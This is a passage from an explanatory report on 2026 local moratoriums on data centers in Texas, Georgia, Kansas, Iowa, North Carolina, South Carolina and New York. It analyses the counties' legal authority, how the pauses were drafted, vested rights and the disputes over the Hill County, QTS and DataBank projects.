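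RCM Hill mainly needed the moratorium gone before July, and the county had already repealed it, so the $100,000 is not a reliable measure of what the company had lost.

Brassell told KXXV that the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways," but that it had revealed projects the county hadn't known about and drawn national attention. In June he had told Goldenstein, a Texas Tribune reporter, that the moratorium was a success because some of the less desirable projects had left. He did not name those projects, so it is hard to check whether they left because of the pause.

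Hillsboro resident Linda Pauley told KXXV that Hill County should have copied the moratorium on new green energy projects that Van Zandt County passed in February. That might not have been legally safer, because the attorney general's opinion was about solar farms and so applies even more directly to a moratorium on green energy.

### The checklist that replaced the pause

At the meeting where they repealed the moratorium, Hill County's commissioners approved a development checklist that residents had proposed. It applies to data centers, power plants, battery storage and other large developments. A developer must submit a complete package before asking the county for an approval, a tax abatement, a road agreement or any other discretionary action.

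The package must identify the owners and include site plans, emergency plans and the project's expected water use, wastewater, air emissions, noise, lighting and economic effects. Developers must also provide studies of roads, groundwater, flooding, emergency services and neighboring properties. They must put money in escrow so the county can hire its own engineers to review the plans. Commissioners asked for additions, including water use during construction, an evacuation plan and notices in newspapers and near the site.

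Brassell told Goldenstein that various state statutes authorized the checklist. A proclamation that commissioners passed at the same meeting cited the county's powers over roads, drainage, floodplains and subdivisions. Those powers could support questions about truck traffic or runoff, but they less clearly support requiring a noise study or an economic forecast. K&L Gates noted that doubts remained about the county's authority for the new process.

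Developers may comply anyway if they want something from the county, such as a tax abatement. A county can refuse an abatement for almost any reason, so it can ask for a noise study before considering one. A company that needs no approval or agreement from the county may be able to ignore the checklist. Brassell's letter to RCM Hill mentioned only one required county permit, for on-site septic systems.

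The table shows what the main county powers can do. The limits on the road and health powers follow the 2023 attorney general opinion.

| County power | What a county can use it for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Permits for road entrances, traffic rules, load limits that the state transportation department accepts, and bonds for damage by overweight trucks | Anything unrelated to the use of county roads |
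| Public health | Enforcing existing health laws | New health rules written for data centers |
| Subdivision and platting | Standards for roads and drainage when an owner divides land | Most of what happens inside the buildings |
| Floodplains and drainage | Conditions on building where floods are likely | The choice of a site on higher ground |
| Septic permits | Standards for an on-site wastewater system | Electricity use, noise and air pollution |
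| Tax abatements | Conditions that a developer must meet to get the tax break | Developers who don't want one |

Hill County also considered adopting national fire safety standards. Greg Brown, president of a local emergency services district, warned that the standards could impose training and equipment requirements that volunteer departments couldn't meet. He predicted the county would lose about five departments within six months. Commissioners postponed the vote and began looking at international model codes, which focus more on buildings. Neighboring Johnson and Ellis counties were already adapting those codes. Hill County planned to hire its own fire marshal to inspect developments.

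### Hood County's two failed votes

Hood County debated a pause three months before Hill County passed one. *The 8 data centers that could transform one Texas county* (Martinez, Tauber and colleagues, 2026) described eight projects in Hood County. Comanche Circle, a complex proposed in the county, would cover 2,600 acres.

On 10 February, commissioners considered a six-month pause. Eight hours into the meeting, according to The Texas Tribune, the county attorney told them about a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican who chaired the Senate Committee on Local Government. State Representative Jared Patterson had also signed the letter, which was addressed to Attorney General Ken Paxton with the subject line "Proposed Illegal County Moratorium on Development."

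The lawmakers wrote that counties had no authority to impose development moratoriums and asked Paxton to investigate any county that imposed one. The Dallas Observer reported that Bettencourt also cited a state law, HB 2559. Commissioners rejected the pause 3–2.

Hood County had a more specific legal argument than Hill County. Its proposal cited subchapter K of chapter 231 of the Local Government Code, according to Texas Policy Research's *Is the State Sovereign?*. Chapter 231 gives some counties zoning powers. Supporters of the pause believed the subchapter let Hood County regulate development, but the power to write development rules doesn't necessarily include the power to halt projects while officials write them.

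County Attorney Matt Mills, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm all concluded that the county could not issue a moratorium, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Pressures DA on Appraisal District Audit*. State Representative Shelby Slawson, a Republican who represents the county, published a letter disagreeing with Bettencourt and Patterson.

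Mills wrote to Paxton on 23 February to ask whether subchapter K allowed a moratorium and, if so, for how long. The next day, commissioners voted down the pause a second time. KERA News (2026) reported that they had also discussed asking Governor Greg Abbott to call a special legislative session on data centers.

Texas law normally gives the attorney general 180 days to respond to a request like Hood County's, which would put the deadline in late August. Lee (2026) cautioned in *North Texas county explores data center moratorium* that the answer might not apply statewide, so it might not help other counties. Holmes was still relying on the 2023 solar opinion when he advised Hill County in May. Before relying on that opinion, a county attorney should check whether Paxton's office has answered Hood County.

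### Developers sue Hood County anyway

Developers sued Hood County twice even though it had rejected a pause, according to the Pulitzer Center, which republished the Tribune's investigation. Commissioners had turned down one developer's concept plan because it lacked important information, such as where the water would come from, and had postponed a vote on another.

In one case, National CRE Holdings and Greenland Capital argued that their plans for two campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow, had been approved automatically under state law. Texas gives counties 30 days to act on certain development plans, and the companies said Hood County had missed the deadline. The county replied that the law, which lists documents such as preliminary plats and site plans, does not cover concept plans.

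District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit in mid-July and barred the companies from bringing it again in the same form, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026). Court filings indicated the companies would appeal. The decision lets Hood County keep reviewing the concept plans, but it doesn't establish that a county can pause development.

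The 30-day deadline makes a pause legally risky for a county. If commissioners told staff to stop processing all data center applications for six months, and a court later found the pause invalid, a developer who had submitted a plat covered by the law could argue that the county approved it by failing to act within 30 days. It would be safer to keep processing those plats and reject incomplete ones in writing, with reasons, before the deadline.

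In July, residents of Granbury, the Hood County seat, also began recall efforts against five city leaders over their handling of Project Patriot. Laura Crawford, a co-founder of the local group Protect the Paluxy Valley, told KERA News that opponents would keep trying to stop the developers from getting water and power.

### State leaders divide before the 2027 session

Developers have threatened to sue other counties too. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, KERA News, 2026) describes efforts to slow data centers as "an uphill battle" because of legal challenges. A small county may give way even when its legal position is reasonable, because it pays lawyers from the same budget as its roads and sheriff.

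Only the legislature can clearly give counties more power. In May, Brassell said that the state lawmakers he had spoken to were concerned about private property rights, and that Abbott and President Trump were pushing for data center construction. At a campaign stop on 30 June, Abbott called for a ban on data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods (Ardary, 2026, *Abbott wants to prohibit building of data centers in rural Texas neighborhoods*).

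A statewide ban of that kind could protect some residents without giving their county any new authority. The area it covered would depend on how lawmakers defined "rural." A limit of 50,000 people per county, for example, would include Hill County, which had about 36,000 residents in the 2020 census, but not Hood County, which had about 62,000.

The disagreement does not follow party lines. Bettencourt, Patterson and Slawson are all Republicans, but they took opposite sides over Hood County. By August, both Democrats and Republicans were calling for limits on data centers' water and power use, but those efforts had made little progress because state leaders were divided, according to *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026).

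The legislature next meets in regular session on 12 January 2027. PBS News reported that a Democrat won the governorship in November, so someone other than Abbott will have to take up his proposal. Lawmakers could ban some projects themselves, let counties regulate or pause them, or write Bettencourt's view into law and forbid county moratoriums. Until they act, a Texas county that passes a pause may do so even though its own attorney can find no statute that grants the power.

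## Drafting and passing a short pause: Milton, Lawrence and northwest Iowa

Milton in Georgia, Lawrence in Kansas and three counties in northwest Iowa all had the zoning power that Hill County lacked. Their legal risk came mainly from how they wrote and passed their pauses. A loosely worded moratorium can stop an office from adding a server room, and passing one slowly gives developers time to apply before it takes effect.

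### Findings and a study plan

A moratorium usually opens with findings of fact that explain why the government needs to stop applications now. A judge will read them if a developer sues. The Woodbury County Board of Supervisors in Iowa found that the county's zoning table had no entry for modern data centers. This finding is useful because anyone can check it and it explains why staff could not simply apply the existing rules.

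General findings are easier to attack. A detailed draft ordinance from the City of Savannah, Georgia, states that large data centers often need millions of gallons of water a day, but one with dry coolers does not. It also states that infrastructure assessments and utility reports support the pause, so a city that copies that sentence needs such documents on file. Governments do copy each other. In July, the Iowa County Board of Supervisors (2026) used nearly the same wording as Woodbury.

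Woodbury's supervisors told staff to use the pause to review the zoning rules, draft definitions and standards, and consult the county attorney, but they set no deadlines. If the zoning commission and the supervisors need four months for notices, hearings and votes, staff would have to finish a draft by late February 2027 to have rules in place before the pause ends in June. By contrast, the plan in Charlotte, North Carolina, gave staff 75 days to study the effects of data centers and another 75 to propose changes to the city code.

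### Which buildings count

Woodbury's pause covers "any type or class of data center," including any facility that "primarily" stores, processes or transmits digital data. That wording excludes a school or hospital with its own server room. But the pause also covers any facility whose principal use "involves" high-density servers or related equipment, and staff must read the definition broadly, so it could include a small internet provider's equipment building.

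Charlotte saved time by using a definition already in its code, but that definition also includes telephone switching systems, according to the city.

Hillsboro, Oregon, tried to be more exact. According to the City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), the 120-day pause applies when a data center takes up more than 20% of a site's floor area, construction value or electrical capacity, or more than 20 MW of that capacity. Under the electrical threshold, the pause could still apply to an ordinary office. For example, a 3,000-square-foot server room using 250 kilowatts in a 100,000-square-foot office with a 1 MW supply would take up 3% of the floor area but 25% of the electrical capacity.

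A minimum size avoids most of these problems and leaves fewer owners with a reason to sue. Savannah's draft applies to data centers of 10 MW or more. A developer could try to stay under that limit by filing separate plans for four 9 MW buildings, so the draft counts data centers as one if they are within 1,000 feet of each other, share infrastructure or have linked owners. It also covers converting any warehouse of 200,000 square feet or more into a data center, regardless of power use.

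A limit based on floor area can miss a small building full of powerful computers. The City of Mattoon's *City Council Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the Illinois city's limit as 21,780 square feet. A 21,000-square-foot building with 300 AI server cabinets, each drawing 100 kilowatts, would use 30 megawatts and would not be covered by the pause.

A pause of a month or two is simpler if it covers every data center, because officials may not yet know what threshold makes sense. Over a year or more, a pause that broad could delay many small projects that nobody objects to.

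### Which applications stop, and who can ask for an exception

Woodbury's pause covers subdivisions, site plans and building permits as well as rezonings and conditional uses, so that it also applies to by-right projects. It bars staff from accepting these applications. If a pause stopped only approvals, applications could pile up, and in some states each one could lock in the old rules.

Many pauses let owners ask for an exception. This can protect the government in court, because an owner may have to present a real project and be refused before suing. Opponents often see these exceptions as a loophole. Woodbury's resolution exempts existing data centers and projects with all their final approvals, but it has no exception process for anyone else.

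Exceptions need clear criteria so that officials can't favor one developer. Savannah's draft lists several criteria, and an applicant must meet all of them. One requires proof that the pause would remove all economically viable use of the land. Few owners could prove that about a pause of a few months, so the process would give the city some legal protection without letting many projects through.

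### An emergency vote or a full hearing

Advance notice of a hearing also warns developers that a pause is coming. Charlotte's council decided on 11 May to pursue a pause and passed it four weeks later, after a hearing on 26 May. The deputy city manager told a committee that anyone who submitted a full set of construction plans before the vote would be exempt (Montes Lara, 2026, *Charlotte City Council inches closer to 150-day data center moratorium*). Full plans take months to prepare, so the exemption mainly helped developers who were already far along. Developers are more likely to rush to file where a simple application is enough to keep a project under the old rules.

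An emergency vote closes that window. Seattle passed an emergency pause in June, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. Washington state law lets a city pass a pause before holding a hearing but requires one within 60 days. Other states allow emergency votes only for urgent threats to health or safety, and a council with no application pending may struggle to show such a threat.

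A full hearing takes longer but leaves less room for a procedural challenge. It can also reveal objections that officials had missed, but only if it goes beyond the minimum. Minutes from Adams County, Iowa (2026) show that its June hearing ran only from 9:23 to 9:31 a.m.

The attorney should also check whether state law requires an ordinance. Woodbury used a resolution, which a board can usually pass faster, but in many places a resolution cannot suspend an ordinance already in force.

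Some councils decided to write rules without a pause. In Aurora, Colorado, the council rejected an emergency moratorium 6–5 and ordered new development standards instead (Denver7, *Aurora City Council rejects six month data center ban*). Henderson, Nevada, had received no new applications and chose to change its process for development agreements (Solis, 2026, *Henderson City Council rejects data center moratorium*). Skipping a pause is reasonable where the council can already refuse a project, but riskier where data centers are a by-right use, because a developer could apply before the new rules are ready.

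### Why six to twelve months is common

Lawyers often consider a pause of six to twelve months defensible, partly because the US Supreme Court said in Tahoe-Sierra that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism. Some state laws also set limits in that range. Washington allows six months, or up to a year with a work plan, and Minnesota allows cities an initial pause of up to a year.

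The length also gives a government time to study the subject, draft rules, publish notices and hold hearings, and few can do all of that in 30 days. Trini Pehlivanoglu, a council member in Lansing, Michigan, considered about 180 days appropriate for listening to the people involved and writing regulations, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

Length alone does not determine whether a pause is legal. Even a short one can be illegal if the government has no good reason for it. Supervisors in Dubuque County, Iowa, lengthened a proposed four-month pause to a year. KHAK reported that the only supervisor to vote against it said a "simple moratorium" was not proper protection for residents or the county.

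Extensions are harder to defend if the government has done little during the first period. Savannah's draft addresses this by allowing a 155-day pause and one extension of up to 60 days, which the council could approve only if it found that the study was unfinished and the pause was still necessary. Otherwise the pause would end automatically. It could not last more than 215 days in total unless a court order had interrupted it. In Logan, Utah, officials said a 180-day pause could run longer if the new ordinance was actively moving through review, according to the minutes of the Logan Municipal Council (2026).

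### Milton: 30 days, then seven months

Milton's council voted unanimously on 15 June for a 30-day pause on data centers of every size. City Attorney Ken Jarrard said that governments with zoning power commonly use pauses to prevent a data center from arriving before they are ready. He wanted the city to be prepared "should we receive an application," which suggests that none was pending.

The 30-day pause would have expired on 15 July, five days before the council's 20 July hearing on a longer extension. The 6 July agenda therefore included a stopgap extension to 21 July to give the city time to meet legal notice requirements, according to the City of Milton's *City Council, staff set to begin public discussion of FY 2027 budget* (2026).

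Two residents spoke at the hearing. The council then unanimously extended the pause for up to 180 days while staff reviewed the zoning rules, the City of Milton reported. The pause should last roughly seven months in total, until around mid-January 2027, unless the council lifts it sooner.

Milton's approach let the council act quickly and still hold a hearing before committing to a long pause. A first period of 45 or 60 days would have avoided the stopgap. The city apparently had no applications, so the pause probably delayed nobody, but it also hasn't been seriously tested.

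### Lawrence: two years with an exception

Lawrence residents objected to a city rule allowing data centers by right in industrial areas. They also worried about Senate Bill 98, a Kansas law that exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax. Holly Krebs, who helped organize the campaign, said the law had increased interest in data center projects across the state, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence community members urge city commission to adopt moratorium on data centers* (2026). On 9 June, she and other residents asked for a three-year pause.

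On 14 July, staff brought back a draft for a 12-month pause with the option to extend. Planning director Jeff Crick told commissioners that new rules could take 12 or 24 months. They unanimously chose a 24-month pause, although Crick knew of no proposed data center in the city. The pause will end in July 2028 unless commissioners repeal it earlier.

Deputy City Attorney Randy Larkin thought a pause of five years or more, or one with no end date, would probably fail in court. "Moratoriums are not favored in the law," he said, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Two years is fairly long, but Crick's estimate gives the city a practical reason for it. The city's case would be weaker if staff finished in a year and commissioners left the pause in place.

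The public argued mostly about exceptions to the moratorium. Michael Almon of the Sustainability Action Network said that a pause the commission could "nullify at will" was not a moratorium, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence City Commission approves 2-year data center moratorium* (2026). Mayor Brad Finkeldei, a lawyer, replied that without an exception process a developer "could sue us tomorrow." With that process, the developer would first need an actual plan, which residents could object to at a public hearing.

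Commissioners kept the exception process but required any exception to be consistent with the intent of the new zoning rules. That answers only part of Almon's objection, since staff haven't written those rules yet. The commission could make the requirement clearer by publishing interim limits on power, water and noise.

Commissioners also started two changes to the zoning code. One would require a special use permit for data centers, and the other would set standards for them after a study of water, energy, noise and other effects. Vice Mayor Mike Courtney said "the teeth" were in these changes. The permit requirement could be ready much sooner than the standards. Passing it first would remove the main danger, that a data center could be built without special approval, even if the pause ended early.

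News reports differ on which data centers the pause covers. The Lawrence Times described it as a pause on large-scale data centers, while the Journal-World said it applied to data center uses in general. Crick said codes normally classify a building by its principal use, which would leave out a server room at a school or hospital. A company planning a small data center would need to check the ordinance itself.

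### Northwest Iowa: three counties respond to one town

In the spring, Salix, a town of about 300 people in Woodbury County, annexed farmland for a possible data center. In response, Plymouth and Sioux counties passed one-year pauses on 16 June, and Woodbury followed a week later. "All three counties are passing moratoriums in response to what one city did," said Woodbury supervisor Matthew Ung, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026).

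Ung acknowledged that the pauses could not stop the Salix project and called Woodbury County's pause an "olive branch." A member of the local plumbers and steamfitters union objected that the county was too quick to block jobs and tax revenue.

Plymouth's pause covers large-scale data centers and industrial battery storage. Sioux County also included battery storage. KLEM reported that Plymouth board chair Don Kass was most concerned about water use and about data centers soon becoming brownfields, which are abandoned industrial sites that can be expensive to reuse.

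Other counties in the area had acted earlier. Dickinson County paused zoning permits for data centers, bitcoin mining, solar and batteries for six months on 12 May, according to *Dickinson County Supervisors Hear Citizen Views on Data Centers*. A week later, O'Brien County passed a pause until 31 December, according to *O’ Brien County Supervisors Press Pause in New Construction*. Emmet County followed in August with a one-year pause, Siouxland Public Media's *Growing Trend* (2026) reported.

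In Salix, the town council first voted 3–2 to support the idea of a one-year pause (Hayworth, 2026, *More than 100 people in Salix, Iowa debate merits of data center*). On 3 August, Google announced that it had finalized an agreement with the utility MidAmerican Energy for a possible data center there (Perez, 2026, *Google finalizes agreement with MidAmerican Energy for possible data center in Salix*). The next day, Woodbury County went to court over the annexation (Hayworth, 2026). Later that month, the council voted 3–2 against the pause (Brummer, 2026, *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium*). The town would still have to rezone the land before Google could build.

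Woodbury County scheduled town hall meetings for its pause, in Moville on 21 September and in Salix on 9 November, according to a county zoning commission packet (2026). Sioux County moved faster. Its supervisors were due to consider final rules and an early end to the pause, according to KIWA Radio's *Sioux County Supervisors to Consider Final Data Center Rules, Lifting Moratorium*. Developers there can check with the county which rules now apply.

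### Charlotte: 150 days, then 11 more months

Charlotte's council began considering a pause after staff told it that a data center under construction near University Place could use up to 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer (WFAE, *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns*, 2026). The pause did not stop that project. A speaker had warned that blocking projects already in the pipeline could leave taxpayers with serious legal costs (WSOC-TV, *Charlotte leaders pass 150-day moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

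The table compares Charlotte's pause with the others. The total length assumes that no government ends its pause early or extends it again.

| Place | First vote in 2026 | First length | Total length | What it covers | Project behind the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milton | 15 June, unanimous | 30 days | About 7 months | All data centers | None known |
| Lawrence | 14 July, unanimous | 24 months | 24 months | Data center uses, with exceptions | None known |
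| Woodbury County | 23 June, 5–0 | 12 months | 12 months | All data centers outside cities | Salix, which it cannot stop |
| Plymouth County | 16 June, 4–0 | 12 months | 12 months | Large data centers and battery storage outside cities | Salix, in a neighboring county |
| Sioux County | 16 June | 12 months | 12 months, unless lifted early | Data centers and battery storage outside cities | Salix, in another county |
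| Charlotte | 8 June, unanimous | 150 days | About 16 months | Telecommunications and data storage facilities | University Place, which continues |

Charlotte's first deadline was 5 November. By then the city had held six public engagement sessions, set up a task force and received a report on local environmental effects from the World Resources Institute, a research group. But it had not finished its rules. On 26 October, the council unanimously extended the pause to 18 October 2027 at the latest. Council member Kimberly Owens said there was no other option (Turner, 2026, *Charlotte extends its data center moratorium for 11 months*).

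The council in Lexington, Kentucky, similarly passed a pause on 9 June that was due to end on 31 October, according to lexingtonky.news' *Lexington pauses data center approvals amid zoning review*. It then extended the pause by a year. A short first period makes a council review its progress in public, but landowners may still face an extension.

North Carolina law allows an extension only if the city has taken the reasonable steps it promised in the original moratorium and new facts justify more time. Charlotte's studies and meetings help meet the first requirement. For the second, the city could cite possible state action. Council members said they were waiting to see whether legislators would change local powers, regulate data centers or pass a two-year statewide pause, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Waiting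 for the state is a weaker reason than finishing a study, because the city cannot control when legislators act. Labor unions had also told some members that the pause was keeping their workers from new jobs. If the legislature has done nothing by October 2027, the council will find another extension harder to justify unless it has drafted rules it can pass under its existing powers.

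## Deciding which projects a pause covers: York County and Orangetown

A pause may exempt the data center that prompted it, because the developer has often filed plans, or even won approval, before residents organize. York County, South Carolina, passed its pause while the developer QTS was partway through building a nine-building campus. Orangetown, New York, left out the DataBank expansion that had taken up its meetings for months. Under South Carolina law, York County had little choice but to exempt any QTS buildings it had already approved, but Orangetown probably could have included the DataBank expansion.

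### When a developer's rights become protected

States differ on how far a project must get before the developer has a vested right to finish it under the old rules. The table shows the general rule in South Carolina and New York, though a court would look closely at the documents in each case.

| Stage of the project | South Carolina | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Planned: the developer has bought land or signed a tax agreement | No vested right from these steps alone | No vested right |
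| Applied for | Usually no vested right yet, though a developer who filed before the county proposed a new rule may argue that the old rules apply | Usually no vested right, because the law in force on the day of the decision applies |
| Approved, with no construction | Vested for two years, with possible extensions | Usually not vested by site plan approval alone |
| Permitted and under construction | Protected under a valid permit | Vested once the developer has done substantial work and spent substantial money under a valid permit |
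| Built | The building can normally stay, but an expansion may need new approval | The same |

South Carolina's rule comes from its Vested Rights Act of 2004. A vested right begins when a local government approves a site-specific plan, even if the developer hasn't started building. The plan must describe the uses and their density or intensity with reasonable certainty. After two years, the developer can ask for one-year extensions, and the local government must grant at least five unless it has changed its rules in a way that prohibits approval.

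New York's rule comes mainly from court decisions, and one of the best known involves Orangetown. In the 1980s, the town revoked a developer's permit for an industrial building after residents objected, then changed the zoning to prohibit it. The developer had already spent heavily on the site. In Town of Orangetown v. Magee (1996), the state's highest court held that the developer had a vested right to build and upheld an award of more than $5 million in damages.

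A fee-in-lieu-of-taxes agreement sets what a company will pay if it builds, but it doesn't normally fix the zoning. South Carolina also allows development agreements, which can fix land-use rules for years. A resident who finds that a county signed an "agreement" with a data center company should check which kind it was.

Some data centers need few new approvals because they move into an existing building. In August, Clarendon County, South Carolina, told residents in a public notice, *Potential Data Center* (2026), that county administrators could not have stopped a data center that had contracted for a building in an industrial park. The notice said that the utility Santee Electric, not the county, owned the building. Zoning applies to private buildings too, so ownership matters less than whether the zoning already allowed a data center there and whether the company still needed a permit.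 The county has since passed a six-month pause, but environmental advocates want a loophole closed, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026).

### How a proposed rule can apply before the final vote

A county ordinance in South Carolina normally needs three readings, which can take a month or more. The pending ordinance doctrine makes it harder for developers to use that time to file plans under the old rules.

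The South Carolina Supreme Court adopted the pending ordinance doctrine in Sherman v. Reavis (1979). It held that a local government could refuse a permit for a use that conflicted with a pending ordinance, as long as the government later passed that ordinance. An ordinance became pending once the governing body had resolved to consider a particular rezoning plan and advertised public hearings on it, so a council member's remark that the county should do something about data centers would not be enough.

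York County used the doctrine months before its pause. On 6 February, the council voted 7–0 on first reading to end by-right approval of data centers in its two industrial zones, according to WRHI's *York County Council Advances New Data Center Regulations in Special Meeting* (2026). Developers there would need a special exception from the Board of Zoning Appeals, and data centers would become a conditional use in business and technology districts. The county said the new rules applied immediately to any new permit application.

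That may have been slightly too early. The public hearing was on 16 March, and South Carolina requires newspaper notice at least 15 days before a zoning hearing. If the county published its notice in late February, a developer who filed on 9 February could argue that the ordinance was not yet pending. A county can avoid this dispute by advertising the hearing before it starts applying the proposed rule.

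The council passed the second reading 5–2 on 16 March, according to Tega Cay Sun's *York County Council Advances Stricter Data Center Regulations* (2026). Industry representatives objected that special exceptions would make decisions more subjective, and this objection has some merit.

The rules still needed a third reading after a committee had looked at decommissioning and on-site power generation. The doctrine supports refusing an application filed in the meantime only if the council eventually passes the ordinance.

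### York County's pause and the nine QTS buildings

The February rules could not undo approvals that QTS already held. The council had approved the company's incentive agreement in September 2023 under the code name Project Cobra, according to WRHI's *York County Council Approves Data Center Moratorium First Reading*. By June 2026, QTS was building a $1 billion campus in the Lake Wylie area and had started only a few of the nine planned buildings.

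The project took up much of the public comment on 15 June, when the council took its first vote on a nine-month pause. Chris Thompson of York said she had waited six months for answers, and speakers asked how much tax revenue the QTS agreement would bring. County Manager Josh Edwards replied that the projections were public and that code names were standard practice in the state. Another resident, Julie Ferrell, asked the council to apply the pause to the five QTS buildings that had not yet entered the permit process.

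Council member William "Bump" Roddey asked whether the pause would affect QTS. When people ask for a moratorium, he said, "they think it's going to shut down the existing approval we already have." Deputy County Attorney Laura Dover called it "a difficult question to answer with specificity," according to WSOC-TV. Roddey moved to get legal advice in a closed session, but nobody seconded the motion, so he abstained, and the pause passed its first reading.

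The next day, a county spokesperson said the pause would apply to all projects except those with established vested rights. This was legally sensible, but the spokesperson didn't say which QTS buildings had those rights, which was what residents wanted to know. QTS said it was continuing to develop its campus in phases and in line with local requirements.

Whether the pause covers the five QTS buildings without permits depends on what the county approved. If it approved one detailed site plan showing all nine buildings, QTS could claim a vested right to build all of them. If it approved only a general layout and required a separate site plan for each building, the pause would be much more likely to cover the five. The approval date also matters. For example, a plan approved in August 2024 would be protected until August 2026, after which QTS would need an extension. Residents can request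 the approved plans, their dates and any extensions from the planning department.

Council member A. Watts Huckabee Sr. thought the county's focus was too narrow. He wanted capacity standards for any industry that needs a lot of power or water, so the county would not face the same problem with the next one. That approach would be fairer to data centers, but the standards would take longer to write. The council kept the pause limited to data centers and told residents it would study household utility rates, limits on generators, heat affecting neighboring land, and noise that existing county rules don't measure.

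On 29 June, the council passed the second reading 7–0, with Roddey now in favor. It gave final approval on 13 July after about an hour of public comment. The vote was 6–0, with Roddey absent, according to Hyslip (2026), in *York County Council approves nine month data center moratorium*. The pause took effect immediately in the county's unincorporated area.

### The order to hold pending applications

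The ordinance stops staff from accepting new site plans or issuing land-use approvals for data centers. It also tells them to hold any applications pending on 13 July. Without that provision, a developer who had filed on 10 July could have argued that the pause did not apply to a plan already under review.

In South Carolina, a pending application usually gives the applicant no vested right, so the county had a reasonable basis for holding it. But if QTS had a valid, approved site plan for a building and needed only a building permit, refusing the permit could interfere with its right to carry out that plan.

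Holding applications also risks automatic approval, as it does for Texas counties. South Carolina treats a complete land development plan as approved if the local authority does not act on it within 60 days. A developer whose plan was complete on 1 July could claim automatic approval on 30 August, and then claim that the approval created a vested right. The county could reply that the pause had suspended the review, but a local ordinance can't override a state law.

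Towns in New York have more room to change state deadlines by local law. The Town of Islip's law pausing battery storage, for example, states that it supersedes state requirements to process or approve applications within set periods. A South Carolina county would need to check whether it has the same power before copying that wording.

According to WSOC-TV, which cited the Rock Hill Herald, York County will probably extend its pause beyond April 2027, partly because it may have trouble finding experts for its study. The council can extend the pause by resolution, without another three readings. An extension would not stop buildings that have vested rights. But if a QTS approval expired during the longer pause, QTS and the county could disagree about whether the county had to renew it.

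### Orangetown proposes a pause without DataBank

Orangetown already had five data centers when its town board considered a pause on 9 June. Supervisor Teresa Kenny recalled that the town had been thrilled when Bloomberg chose it for a data center in 2009. Ms. Fan, who lives across the state line in Bergen County, New Jersey, told the board that noise from the Bloomberg site typically exceeded 75 to 80 decibels. She played a recording made in her home (Garvey, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Proposed in Orangetown*). She said an inspector had come on a Tuesday, when the site was quiet, but the noise came on Thursdays and Saturdays.

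Most of the speakers wanted to stop DataBank's second building. The company had opened a 145,000-square-foot data center beside Lake Tappan, a drinking water reservoir, and first proposed a second building of the same size. It later cut the second building to 77,862 square feet and dropped plans for a new electrical substation, saying the existing one could serve both buildings.

The board voted unanimously to pay the planning firm AKRF $31,000 to draft a pause, study the effects of data centers and prepare zoning changes, Traster reported. Kenny said the pause would not apply to DataBank because its application was already before the town's planning board and "we can't interfere with the Planning Board."

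Orangeburg resident Chris Kielbiowski called the exemption a carve-out, saying, "It protects the developer, not the community." David Rosen, whose property borders the campus, leads a coalition of New York and New Jersey residents. He disputed Kenny's legal argument, saying that writing zoning laws was the town board's job and did not interfere with the planning board.

Rosen had the stronger argument about what the town board could do. Although the town board could not tell the planning board how to vote on DataBank, it could have changed the law the planning board had to apply, or suspended decisions on all data centers for a few months. The Town of Bedford's *Local Law No. 6-2024* (2024), also in New York, suspended the processing of land-use approvals for battery storage. In June 2026, the Town of York (2026), a New York town unrelated to York County, proposed a 12-month pause on issuing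 land-use approvals and building permits for data centers. A pause on issuing approvals can stop an application that a company has already filed.

Opponents also argued that the pause should cover the expansion because DataBank hadn't built it yet, according to News 12's *Crowds pack Orangetown Town Hall as controversial data center expansion* (2026). Their argument fits New York's general rule that an application alone does not create a vested right. DataBank might have answered that the two buildings were a single project. New York courts have sometimes protected later phases when a developer's early work served a whole approved development, and DataBank says its existing substation can serve both buildings. But the company would have had to show that the town had approved the second building as part of the original project.

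### Reasons for leaving the expansion out

The town still had reason to be careful, because New York courts can apply the old law to an application if officials delayed it in bad faith until they could change the rules. DataBank had been appearing before the planning board for more than a year, and a pause passed just as the board was about to decide could have led the company to claim such a delay.

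New York's highest court has also warned local governments against stopping a project merely to satisfy angry neighbors. In Belle Harbor Realty Corp. v. Kerr (1974), it required a local government to show that it was responding to a serious problem, that its response was reasonably likely to help, and that it was actively working to fix the problem. New York City met that test because the sewers near a proposed nursing home were badly overloaded. To defend a pause that covered DataBank, Orangetown would have needed similar evidence about local power, noise or water.

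Kenny also gave a practical reason for passing a pause that didn't cover DataBank. She said other companies wanted to build in Orangetown because it already had the infrastructure data centers need. A town with five data centers and interest from more developers could reasonably want new rules before the next application.

DataBank argued that the town should judge the company's building on the facts. Its attorney, Lino Sciaretta, told the planning board, "This is not a popularity contest," and pointed out that Orangetown already allowed data centers in the same light industrial zone. The zoning does not list data centers as a permitted use, and the town has instead relied on a building inspector's decision from 17 years ago, which Rosen said nobody had produced in writing. If that decision was invalid, DataBank might need a zoning change or a variance even without a pause.

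DataBank chief executive Raul Martynek said the industry was "being singled out" (Hopwood, 2026, *Data center fight grows in Orangetown as moratoriums loom*). He argued that data centers support modern life and bring in a lot of tax revenue. Another DataBank executive, JP Laqueur, told News 12 (2026) that much of the opposition came from fear of AI, although data centers had existed for 30 years. The Orangetown site serves health care and banking companies, unlike a campus built only to train AI models, but this difference doesn't resolve neighbors' complaints about generators and noise.

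Opponents said the data center would use as much power as 35,000 households. DataBank estimated that the first building would use 214,445 megawatt-hours a year and the second, the expansion, 107,222. At the national average for household use, that is about 30,600 homes for both buildings and 10,200 for the expansion. Both figures would be higher for New York homes, which use less electricity than average. A pause on the expansion would affect a third of the total estimated use.

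### The environmental review and the August vote

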